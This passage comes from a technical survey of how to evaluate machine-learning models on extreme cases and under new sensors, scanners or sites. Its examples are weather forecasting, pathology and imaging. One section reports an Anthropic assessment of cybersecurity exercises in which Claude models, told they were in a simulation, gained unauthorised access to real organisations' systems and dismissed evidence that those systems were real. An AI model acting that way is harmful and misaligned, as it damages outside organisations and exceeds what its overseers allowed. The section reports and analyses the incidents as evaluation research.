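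Biegert and colleagues also summarise parallel work on the year 2022, in which all the models shared the same starting data and reference. HRES performed best on observed records. After recalibration, it was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. With a squared-error score weighted towards extremes, it was worst at longer lead times. The AI models erred mainly by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. The researchers attribute the different rankings mostly to poor calibration, which a user can partly correct, rather than to differences in how well the models tell extreme days from ordinary ones.

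#### Probabilistic AI models

Dumé reported in June 2026, in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that Zhang's team was testing probabilistic AI models and suspected that these models would have similar limits. Probabilistic models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts, so evaluators can compare them directly with the physics-based ensemble. Two other teams published such comparisons in October 2026.

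Wessel and colleagues tested two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. They set the thresholds using 1979–2017 data and kept all the cases. They reported the Brier skill, the percentage by which a model's Brier score improves on that of the physics-based ensemble. For heat records three days ahead, the Brier skill was 24% for WeatherNext 2 and 21% for WeatherGen. Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast, and a simple correction improved the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by 14%.

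They also counted the records that exceeded every member of an ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records, depending on the lead time, and WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17%. This count includes only cases where a record occurred, so an ensemble can lower it by spreading its members too widely. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed only 9–16%, but it also predicted records too often; three days ahead, only 72% as many records occurred as it predicted. WeatherNext 2 had a low miss rate and predicted about the right number of records, which makes its result more convincing.

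These results used HRES-fc0 as the reference. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again did better on records, with a Brier skill of 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. This check is not fully independent because both reference datasets use station measurements, but neither AI model was trained directly on those measurements.

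Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, against ERA5. They moved the threshold beyond the old record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' improvement in twCRPS grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it.

The larger figure overstates how well WeatherNext 2 predicts extreme heat. Only 28 grid-cell cases in the year exceeded the higher threshold, and on those its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's overall advantage came from predicting extreme heat less often when none occurred. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat this extreme 8.3 times as often as it happened, perhaps because its own climate differs from that of the ERA5 data used to set the thresholds. Avoiding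 false alarms is a skill, but it does not show that a model predicts the worst heat well. The results for cold are better evidence that WeatherNext 2 can predict extremes when they occur. On the 203 cases more than two standard deviations beyond the cold record, its average twCRPS was 0.38 K, compared with 0.74 K for the physics-based ensemble.

The gains for wind were smaller, and they shrank for events further beyond the record. Two days ahead, at the old record, three of the four AI models had a twCRPS 16–19% better than that of the physics-based ensemble, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, two of those three models were almost 5% worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen was better than the ensemble throughout.

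A model can likewise predict a tropical cyclone's position well but its strength poorly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues converted each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a map of probability density and scored the density at the storm's true position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, its peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. The researchers took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging, so averaging does not explain FGN's weak winds. The cause may be its training data, ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. The researchers also chose storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so the test does not measure how often a model predicts a cyclone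 that never forms.

#### What remains of the original finding

The original observation still holds for the unadjusted output of the single-value models. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2020, GraphCast predicted 1,210 wind records two days ahead, compared with 2,676 in its reference dataset, and HRES predicted 4,438, compared with 5,096 in its own. A warning service that acted only when GraphCast's forecast passed the old record would miss many storms. In the later work, AI models, including the ensembles, are still weakest on wind.

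Probabilistic AI models did better than physics-based models on proper scores for record heat, and station measurements support this result. The broader claim that physics-based models forecast records better therefore no longer holds for heat. For single-value forecasts of heat and cold, which models rank higher depends on the reference data.

These studies do not settle whether AI models can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on that ability. Unlike the cyclone-removal experiment, these studies did not control whether the training data contained similar weather from elsewhere.

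### Too few extreme cases

Even a correctly selected tail usually contains few cases. Suppose a model makes 10 errors on 225 cases, about the size of the channel-flow tails. Its error rate is 4.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 8.0%. This is the Wilson interval, which for k errors in n cases is approximately

[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84).

If the same model has a 3% error rate on a large reference test set, the evaluator cannot conclude that it does worse in the tail. With 2 errors in 45 cases, the error rate is again 4.4%, but the interval widens to 1.2–14.8%. Even a model that makes no errors on 225 cases could have a true error rate as high as about 1.7%.

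Comparing two models on the same cases requires a different calculation, because only the cases that exactly one model fails help show which is better. Suppose model A makes 10 errors, model B makes 16, and they share 6. Then A alone fails on 4 cases and B alone on 10. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 cases would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The tail set therefore provides little evidence that A is better, even though B made 60% more errors.

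The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. A heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells, and a model that misses one of them will probably miss the rest. If n cases fall into equal groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 225 cases from 15 storms and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 225 / 8, or about 28. The interval around 4.4% runs from about 1% to 19%. In practice, nobody knows ρ exactly. Wessel and colleagues instead drew random blocks of five consecutive days from their data and recalculated the scores, repeating this 2,000 times to see how much the results varied. Resampling whole days keeps neighbouring grid cells together.

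Dividing the tail into types makes the samples even smaller. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, compared Pangu-Weather with the physics-based model on 104 storms. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 9.4% larger on the 14 storms that turned suddenly, but 32.9% smaller on the 7 that looped, another unusual kind of path. A few storms could determine either average. The researchers also classified the storms by the path they eventually took, which is outcome selection, so a forecaster who predicted a sudden turn for every storm would do well on the 14 and badly on most of the others.

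Weighting a score toward the tail does not make up for a shortage of extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could identify the better of two forecasts when the tail contained about five observations. An ordinary logarithmic score over all the cases was at least competitive with the tail-weighted scores, and much more sensitive in some comparisons. The two forecasts also differed outside the tail, and the weighted scores discarded that evidence. If a model is better only in the tail, the evaluator still needs more extreme cases, and halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many.

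### A narrow range of outcomes

Some common scores, such as R², fall in the tail even when the errors stay the same size. R² compares the squared error with the variance of the outcomes in the test set. Suppose the typical error is 1 everywhere. In a reference test set where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, R² is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. In a tail where the standard deviation is only 1.5, it is 1 − 1/2.25 = 0.56. An evaluator who saw only the two R² values would think the model was much less accurate in the tail, although its errors were the same size.

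If a model's typical error is 1 and the standard deviation of the tail is 0.8, R² is −0.56, so always guessing the tail's average would have been more accurate. That is an unfair baseline, because nobody knew the average before the test. Pooling the lowest and highest outcomes inflates R² instead. If half of them are near −10 and half near +10, the standard deviation is about 10, and the same error gives an R² of 0.99. Correlation between predictions and outcomes has a similar weakness.

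In a likely example from the weather studies, Biegert and colleagues measured skill as the improvement over a forecast that uses only each place's overall distribution of weather. At short lead times, skill was generally lowest in the tropics. They think this is probably because tropical weather varies less, so the simple forecast is already good and leaves little room for improvement.

To avoid this mistake, the evaluator should report the error in the units of the outcome, such as degrees or metres per second, next to the standard deviation of each test set. Alternatively, the evaluator can divide the squared errors in the tail by the variance of the reference test set, which puts both R² values on the same scale. In the example above, both would then be 0.96.

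The twCRPS has a related problem. Raising its threshold removes part of the integral, so the score of an unchanged forecast can only fall or stay the same. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore divided each model's score by the physics-based ensemble's score at the same threshold. But this ratio also improves when the ensemble gets worse, as it did for the most extreme heat, so evaluators should report both scores along with the ratio.

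## Testing with a different sensor, device or place of use

Extreme cases drawn from the original setup can't show how a model performs under a different one, however well an evaluator selects and scores them. To find out how the model performs with next year's sensor or at another hospital, the evaluator has to collect data under those conditions. A new device or site usually changes several things at once, so the evaluator also has to design the test to identify which of them affected the score.

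### What changes

A digital camera's sensor turns light into an electrical signal, and software then reduces noise, adjusts colours and writes a file. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that these later steps cannot restore what the sensor failed to record. Three settings control the exposure. A higher ISO makes the sensor more sensitive but adds noise, a slower shutter lets in more light but blurs movement, and a wider aperture lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. Two photographs can therefore be equally bright but differ in noise, blur and focus.

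Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) write in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* that the scanners that digitise glass slides of tissue differ in colour response, resolution, compression and image post-processing. Laboratories also preserve, cut and stain tissue differently, so images from two hospitals can differ even if both use the same scanner model.

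Even with the same scanner and staining, another hospital may treat sicker patients, use a different grading manual, or act on the model's output without a second opinion. To check whether the two sites label differently, the evaluator can ask the new site's annotators to label some of the old site's cases. The choice of reference can matter as much as the model. For example, one ranking of weather models reversed when the reference dataset changed.

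A simulator's setup can also differ between training and testing. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) trained models on simulated blocks of material whose stiffest parts were 90 or 100 times as stiff as the background, then tested them on blocks with ratios of 50 and 75. The equations and the solver stayed the same, but the generator that made the training blocks could not have produced the test blocks.

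### Recording the same objects twice

In paired capture, the evaluator records the same objects with each instrument or setting. The correct labels stay the same, so a systematic difference between the model's predictions must come from the recording.

Baek and colleagues used this design for ImageNet-ES. They displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, under many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. This produced 202,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of two image classifiers on the 1,000 photographs reserved for testing.

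| Images | ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) | DINOv2-g (1.1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| Automatic exposure | 32.2% | 84.3% |
| Average of 27 manual settings | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Best manual setting | 80.1% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50's accuracy on the same pictures was 80.1% at the best manual setting but about 5% at the worst ones. Automatic exposure did badly, probably because camera makers design it to please people, whereas some of the images the models classified best looked washed out to human viewers. The comparison with the original files is less controlled, because the originals never passed through the screen and camera. The best setting also has a slight advantage, because Baek and colleagues chose it by its accuracy on the test images.

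Adding two advanced methods of digital alteration to the training of a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C, the collection of digitally corrupted photographs, from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the training images with real captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. Those captures came from the same camera and room as the test images, so the gain may not carry over to another camera. Photographs of a flat screen also don't show how light falls on solid objects.

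Tissue slides suit paired capture because a laboratory can scan the same slide many times. To build the dataset in *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out ten matching regions from each slide. When they plotted the brightness and colour of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that they seemed alike, but most separated clearly when the team compared each image with its partner from a reference scanner. The first plot hid these differences because tissue varies more than scanners do. For example, if brightness ranges from 100 to 200 across slides on one scanner and a second scanner adds 5 to every image, the two ranges overlap almost completely, yet every pair differs by 5.

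Pairs also allow a test without correct labels. Ryu and colleagues had a model mark the cancerous areas in each scan and measured how well its markings agreed between scanners, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The ten pairs of scanners averaged 84.9, and the worst pair scored 75.6. A model can score well on agreement without being accurate. One that marked nothing would score 100, and a model that Ryu and colleagues trained too strongly for agreement drifted towards trivial answers. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy on labelled cases next to the agreement score.

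Thiringer and colleagues scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients on five devices and tested 14 models that turn tissue images into features. Simple classifiers then used these features to predict the tumour's grade and the results of routine laboratory tests. The main metric was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC changed little between scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. If a new scanner lowers every predicted probability by 0.1, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but everyone who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.6 now falls below a cut-off of 0.5. A clinic acts on the cut-off, so the evaluator should also measure the model's performance at that cut-off.

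Paired capture cannot measure the effect of anything that happened before the recording. All 384 slides in the study came from one hospital in Stockholm, so it covers only that hospital's patients and staining. Paired capture also cannot be used when the object does not stay still, such as a wild animal in front of a camera trap.

### Comparing collections from several sites

More often, the evaluator takes existing data from several sites or devices, keeps some of them out of training and tests on those. The best-known older results come from WILDS. Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise tumour tissue, and its accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals but 70.3% on images from another hospital. For identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, the macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0 with new cameras. Macro F1 is lowered by both missed animals and false identifications,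 and it gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

These numbers describe realistic changes, but they do not show what caused the loss of accuracy. The hospitals differed in their patients, staining and scanners, and each camera trap had its own lighting, angle, background and mix of animals. The results also do not show how much accuracy models usually lose, because Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift caused a large drop. They also examined several real shifts that did not cause a large drop, including one between locations in driving videos.

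Studies of medical imaging have found that models lose very different amounts of performance when the scanner changes. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, reported an average F1 of 0.683 for finding dividing cells when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the model had trained on one other scanner. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found a loss in 11 of 14 comparisons. The average loss was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT.

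The more recent *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) distinguishes a poor cut-off from a poor ability to recognise dividing cells. It used breast cancer images from three scanners, with 50 patients per scanner, and held out one scanner at a time. Large models recognised dividing cells well on the unseen scanner but were too slow to check every cell, so the researchers trained small networks to reproduce their outputs. On the unseen scanner, one large model had an F1 of 0.814, and the small network trained from it had 0.725.

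Part of that gap arose because the cut-off chosen on the old scanners no longer suited the small network's scores, although the network still ranked the cells fairly well. Adjusting the cut-off raised its F1 to 0.762 without retraining. Gao and colleagues chose the new cut-off using the large model's predictions on unlabelled images from the new scanner, and it worked as well as one chosen with the correct labels. A model that fails on a new device may therefore need only a new cut-off, and an evaluator can check this before recommending retraining.

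A multi-site collection can also leave out the change that matters most. All 17 of the satellite-imagery tests by Ekim and colleagues stay within one satellite source, so they cannot measure how a model would perform on images from a new satellite.

### Trials in the place of use

In a field trial, people use the model where it will eventually work, and its outputs affect what happens next. Stored data cannot reproduce this effect. For example, when a robot moves its arm differently, its camera records different images afterwards.

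Shithil and Liu (2026) came close to such a trial in *SEVI*, where they trained a real robot arm to insert a USB connector. A second model predicted whether the arm's next movement would lead to an unsafe event, such as pressing too hard, and handed control to a recovery program if the risk was too high. With unfamiliar objects on the table and new cable layouts, this safety model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe runs the model detects, which fell from 82% to 57%, and the share of safe runs it accepts, which rose from 86% to 91%. The model had become more permissive, which is worse for safety than the drop in balanced accuracy suggests.

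Because the arm was moving, the trial could also count unsafe events directly. Over a three-hour training session, the robot averaged 15 with the new safety model and 35 with an older one. These counts include the effects of the recovery program and of what the robot learned during the session. A test on recorded movements would have missed both effects.

Field trials are slow, and serious failures may be too rare to measure. They also can't test two models on exactly the same events, since each model's outputs affect what happens next. A common precaution is to record the model's outputs for a while before anyone acts on them. This shows how the model performs on the new inputs, but not how staff respond to its warnings or the consequences of its mistakes.

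### When an AI agent's actions become real

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and their conditions of use can change unintentionally. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four such cases involving its Claude models. During cybersecurity exercises, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

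The conditions of use changed, not how extreme the inputs were. An action that solves an exercise on a practice machine harms someone when the machine belongs to a company. A harder exercise that was properly sealed off would not have tested for this. The mistaken connection to real systems made the harm possible, but it doesn't explain why the models continued. Their inputs came to include considerable evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards dismissing or misreading that evidence.

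Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits "did not adequately model the conditions" of the incidents. It suggests that training may have contributed, because many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may assume it is in one whenever the evidence is unclear.

Testing for the problem afterwards is difficult. Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, in which its newer models took harmful actions less often than the worst of the earlier ones. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the result applies to real systems. It also restarted models from fixed points in the original records and edited the evidence they saw, which resembles paired capture. One model became much less likely to attack when the evidence indicated that nobody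 had authorised the attack. Another hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unmistakable. A trial on real systems would be the most direct test, but any failure would harm outsiders.

### Separating the instrument from the case mix

A new site may score lower because its equipment suits the model less well or because it sees more difficult cases. If both sites record how severe each case is, the evaluator can separate the two effects. The overall accuracy is

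accuracy = Σ (share of group g) × (accuracy in group g), summed over the groups.

Suppose a model trained at an old site has the following results there and at a new site.

| Site | Mild cases | Accuracy, mild | Severe cases | Accuracy, severe | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 96% | 30% | 90% | 94.2% |
| New | 40% | 92% | 60% | 84% | 87.2% |

The overall accuracy is 7.0 points lower at the new site. To remove the effect of the mix, the evaluator combines the new site's accuracies with the old site's shares:

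0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 84% = 89.6%.

With the same mix of cases, accuracy would still fall from 94.2% to 89.6%. The change in setup therefore accounts for 4.6 points of the 7.0-point drop, and the change in the mix of cases accounts for the other 2.4.

The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator changes the mix first, applying the new site's shares to the old site's accuracies gives 92.4%, so the mix accounts for 1.8 points and the setup for 5.2. The order matters because the model's accuracy is 6 points lower on severe cases than on other cases at the old site, but 8 points lower at the new one. Averaging the two orders gives 4.9 points for the setup and 2.1 for the mix. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of average to divide their small networks' improvement between two repairs. Either order is acceptable, but evaluators should report which one they used.

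Sampling error matters more here. With 200 mild and 300 severe cases from the new site, the figure of 89.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points, even if the old site's accuracy is known exactly. The evaluator could conclude that the setup lowered accuracy, but not that the drop was exactly 4.6 points.

In this calculation, "the setup" means everything except the recorded mix. It includes the scanner, the staining, the labelling and differences between patients within a group, since a severe case at a specialist hospital may be worse than a severe case elsewhere. Both sites must also define "severe" the same way. To isolate the scanner's effect, the evaluator would have to scan some of the same slides on both machines.

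The shares should come from records or correct labels, not from the model's own outputs. Some methods estimate the mix at a new site from the model's predictions, on the assumption that the model still scores each kind of case the same way. Gao and colleagues tried three of these methods. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but a small network flagged only 21%. The methods produced estimates between 4% and 9% because they treated the scanner's effect on the scores as a change in the mix.

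Some scores, such as F1, depend on the proportion of each class in the test data. Suppose a model detects 80% of dividing cells and correctly rejects 80% of other cells at two sites. Its F1 is 0.74 at a site where 35% of the cells are dividing, but 0.62 at a site where 20% are. Evaluators can avoid mistaking this difference for a change in the model's performance if they report the detection and rejection rates separately.

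Another way to separate the effects is to test each one on its own. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) does this with one test for differences in image appearance between sites and another for differences in the mix of cancer grades.

### Checking whether the new data are simply harder

Even with the same mix of cases, the new site's data may be harder for any model, for example because its images are blurrier. To check this, the evaluator trains a second model with data from the new site and tests both models on the same new cases. Koh and colleagues recommend this comparison because a model's score on the old site's data does not show how well any model could do on the new site's data.

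One of their examples is a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so a model could score low in a new region even if it had trained on images from there. The model scored 49.6% when its training images came only from other countries, and 63.3% when some came from the test countries. The task was therefore feasible there, and much of the original model's error came from having trained elsewhere.

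In the two-site example, suppose a second model, trained partly on the new site's cases, reaches 91.2% there. The first model scored 87.2% on the same cases, so training on the new setup could recover 4.0 points of the original 7.0-point drop. The remaining 3.0 points may reflect harder data. This split differs from the one between setup and mix, because training on severe cases from the new site can improve accuracy on them whichever cause made the first model fail. The two splits should therefore not be added together.

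For a fair comparison, both models should train on the same number of cases, so the evaluator should replace some of the old training cases with new ones rather than add to them. No patient should appear in both the training and the test data. If the second model does much better, the result is easy to interpret. If it doesn't, the new data may be harder, the model may have had too few new cases to learn from, or it may be unable to fit both sites at once.

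A setup can be harder for models even when they were trained on data from it. *Mind the Gap* (2022) compared models that outline tumours on slides from several scanners. Every model did worst on the CS2 scanner, although all of them had been trained on its images. An evaluator who had held out the CS2 and looked only at the drop in score would have wrongly attributed some of that difficulty to unfamiliarity.

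The tumour-tissue result in WILDS has this weakness because it compares images from different hospitals, so the fall from 93.2% to 70.3% may be partly due to a difference in difficulty. The camera-trap comparison is safer because Koh and colleagues divided a large number of cameras at random, so the old and new ones are about equally difficult on average.

### Setups are the sample

To make a claim about new scanners in general, the evaluator needs a sample of scanners, and the sample size is the number of scanners, not the number of images. Suppose a model classifies 90% of 10,000 images correctly on one new scanner. If the images are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, but it applies only to that scanner, and testing one scanner gives no information about how much accuracy varies between scanners.

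With several scanners, the evaluator can measure that variation. If the average accuracy over k scanners has a standard deviation of s between scanners, and each scanner has plenty of images, the approximate 95% margins are

for the average of all such scanners: t × s / √k

for the next single scanner: t × s × √(1 + 1/k).

Here t is a multiplier from standard statistical tables, and it grows as k shrinks. For five scanners with an average accuracy of 90% and a standard deviation of 4 points, t is 2.78. The margin is about 5 points for the overall average and about 12 points for the next scanner, whose accuracy could plausibly be as low as 78%. More images from the same five scanners would hardly change either margin.

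The formulas treat the scanners as random draws from the ones that hospitals use, which is rarely true. Two of the five scanners in the study by Thiringer and colleagues are the same model and produce images that look identical to the eye, so the study covers four scanner models from three manufacturers. It tested 14 image models. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 for sensitivity to laboratory procedures and scanners, and found weaknesses in all of them. Testing more image models shows how widespread a weakness is among them, but does not increase the number of scanners.

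Published margins of error often leave out the variation between devices or places. Gao and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the images and the training runs, but kept the same three scanners each time, so the margins don't apply to a fourth. Shithil and Liu used the same arm and cameras in all three training sessions, and the tumour-tissue test in WILDS uses a single new hospital. The camera-trap data are much better in this respect, with 323 cameras in total.

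An evaluator who can label 2,000 images will usually learn more from 200 images on each of ten scanners than from 2,000 on one. No images from a test scanner should be used in training, and the results should include each scanner's score, because a good average can hide one device on which the model fails. A new scanner may also score lower than any in the sample. Ryu and colleagues describe their lowest agreement score, 75.6, as a lower bound, but it is only the lowest among the ten pairs formed by five scanners, and a sixth scanner could agree less well with any of those five.

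## Whether results on one kind of test predict results on the other

Testing on new equipment takes time and money, and sometimes the equipment isn't available yet. An evaluator who has data only from the old setup might hope to use a stress test to predict how models will perform on the new one. To check whether this works, researchers would need to score many models on a reference test set, on a tail subset and under a changed setup. The stress test helps if the tail scores predict the changed-setup scores better than the reference scores do. Very few studies have made this comparison, so most of the evidence is indirect.

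### Reasons for and against expecting a link

The main reason to expect a link is that better models tend to do better on both kinds of test. A model that recognises tumours by cell shape will probably do better on rare tumours, and on a new scanner, than one that relies on stain colour. In BREEDS, where the test groups came from the same dataset but were absent from training, Santurkar and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the familiar groups also lost a smaller fraction of that accuracy on the new groups. Results on extreme cases are also directly relevant if the new setup only makes those cases more common.

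The main reason to doubt a link is that the causes of failure differ. A model usually fails on tail cases because it trained on few similar ones. With a new sensor, it may fail even on ordinary readings, as the vibration alarm did.

The two scores may correlate strongly only because both rise with reference accuracy, in which case the tail score adds nothing to what the evaluator already knew from the reference test set.

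### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equal reference scores can behave differently. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on reference data but work differently. To look for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting values. If a mismatch between the training data and the new conditions were the only cause of failure, all the copies should fail in the same way.

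They used three kinds of stress test. A stratified evaluation divides existing test data into groups, such as skin types, and scores each group. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a different distribution, such as artificially altered images or data from another instrument. A contrastive evaluation modifies individual inputs and checks whether the output responds as it should. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, made a similar check on two models that predict survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Doctors expect that predicted survival will never rise with cancer stage if everything else stays the same. Both models broke this rule, in very different ways, despite being trained on the same data.

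D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of the ResNet-50 image classifier. The copies had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the image corruptions, such as pixelation, which is unsurprising because the copies scored almost the same on the ordinary photographs. Accuracy on one corruption also did not reliably predict accuracy on another, and this result is more informative because those scores varied much more.

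The retinal experiment used a real change of instrument, testing ten copies of a model on photographs from four camera types used in training and a fifth that was not. The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. AUC varied more between copies on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. Chance could explain part of this, since there were only 287 images from the new camera and 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for sample size (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras but differed clearly in reliability on the fifth.

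The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could explain the variation for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), but was a less likely explanation for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03). But the researchers tested four skin types, and at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance. They describe the result as exploratory.

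The retinal and skin experiments show that copies of a model can differ in ways their reference scores don't reflect. But because the two experiments used different models, they don't show whether a copy that does well on an unusual group will also do well on an unfamiliar camera.

### Simulating the new scanner

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial perturbations often carried over little or not at all to natural changes. Whether it carries over seems to depend on how closely the artificial change resembles the natural one. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), robustness to artificial blur strongly predicts robustness to real blur, while robustness to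 other common corruptions has shown no correlation with robustness to natural changes.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried a more realistic imitation in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generative model on medical images labelled with the scanner type. The model infers a compressed description of a patient's image, changes the scanner type and rebuilds the image to estimate how it would have looked on another scanner, with the anatomy largely preserved.

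For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on images from either Philips or IDC scanners, and tested them on real images from the other manufacturer. They matched the real test images to the original ones by age group and share of pneumonia cases, which left 6,179 Philips images and 2,542 IDC images. They then compared how much each classifier's score changed on the real images with how much it changed on simulated ones, and on images altered in five simple ways, such as blurring or higher contrast. In further experiments, they changed the patients' recorded sex, or both the sex and the scanner.

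| Change | Correlation with the real change, simulation | Correlation, best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Chest X-rays, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays, scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammograms, scanner | 0.69 | lower |

Scores fell on Philips images but rose on IDC images, so a new scanner can make a task easier. The simulation predicted the rise, but the simple alterations did not.

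The correlation of 0.93 exaggerates how well the simulation can compare models. It combines nine classifiers tested on Philips images with nine tested on IDC images, so a method could get a high correlation by predicting only each group's average change. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the scanner change τ was 0.49, which means the simulation ranked 114 of the 153 pairs of classifiers correctly. Of the 153 pairs, 81 compare a classifier tested on Philips images with one tested on IDC images. If every score moved in the same direction as its group's average, the simulation ranked all 81 correctly but only 33 of the other 72, where guessing would give 36. The simulation may therefore be good at predicting whether a scanner will cause problems but poor at predicting which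 model will handle the change best. For the other two chest X-ray experiments τ was 0.70 and 0.83, too high to result from the group averages alone.

The mammogram classifiers graded breast density in four categories. They were trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from three others, with the mix of densities matched. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in AUC in 96% of cases but often underestimated its size. On the 2000D scanner, the simulation's average error was 0.031 in AUC, hardly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple alterations. On the Lorad scanner, its error was slightly larger than that of every simple alteration.

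This method also requires images from the new scanner, because the generative model has to be trained on them. The images don't need diagnostic labels, so the method could help a hospital that doesn't have any for its new scanner.

All of these are perturbation tests and none selects extreme cases from existing data, so they provide only indirect evidence about tail subsets. They suggest that a test predicts results under a change well when it reproduces the cause of that change. If the change is a new instrument, a tail subset recorded with the old one cannot do this.

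### Accuracy on the line

Copies of one model have nearly the same reference accuracy. Across models of very different quality, reference accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its reference accuracy. On several datasets the points lay close to a straight line after both axes had the same rescaling:

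Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line has intercept a and slope b, and R² measures how closely the points follow the line.

| Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, a new version of a test set of small photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new version of the ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
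| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

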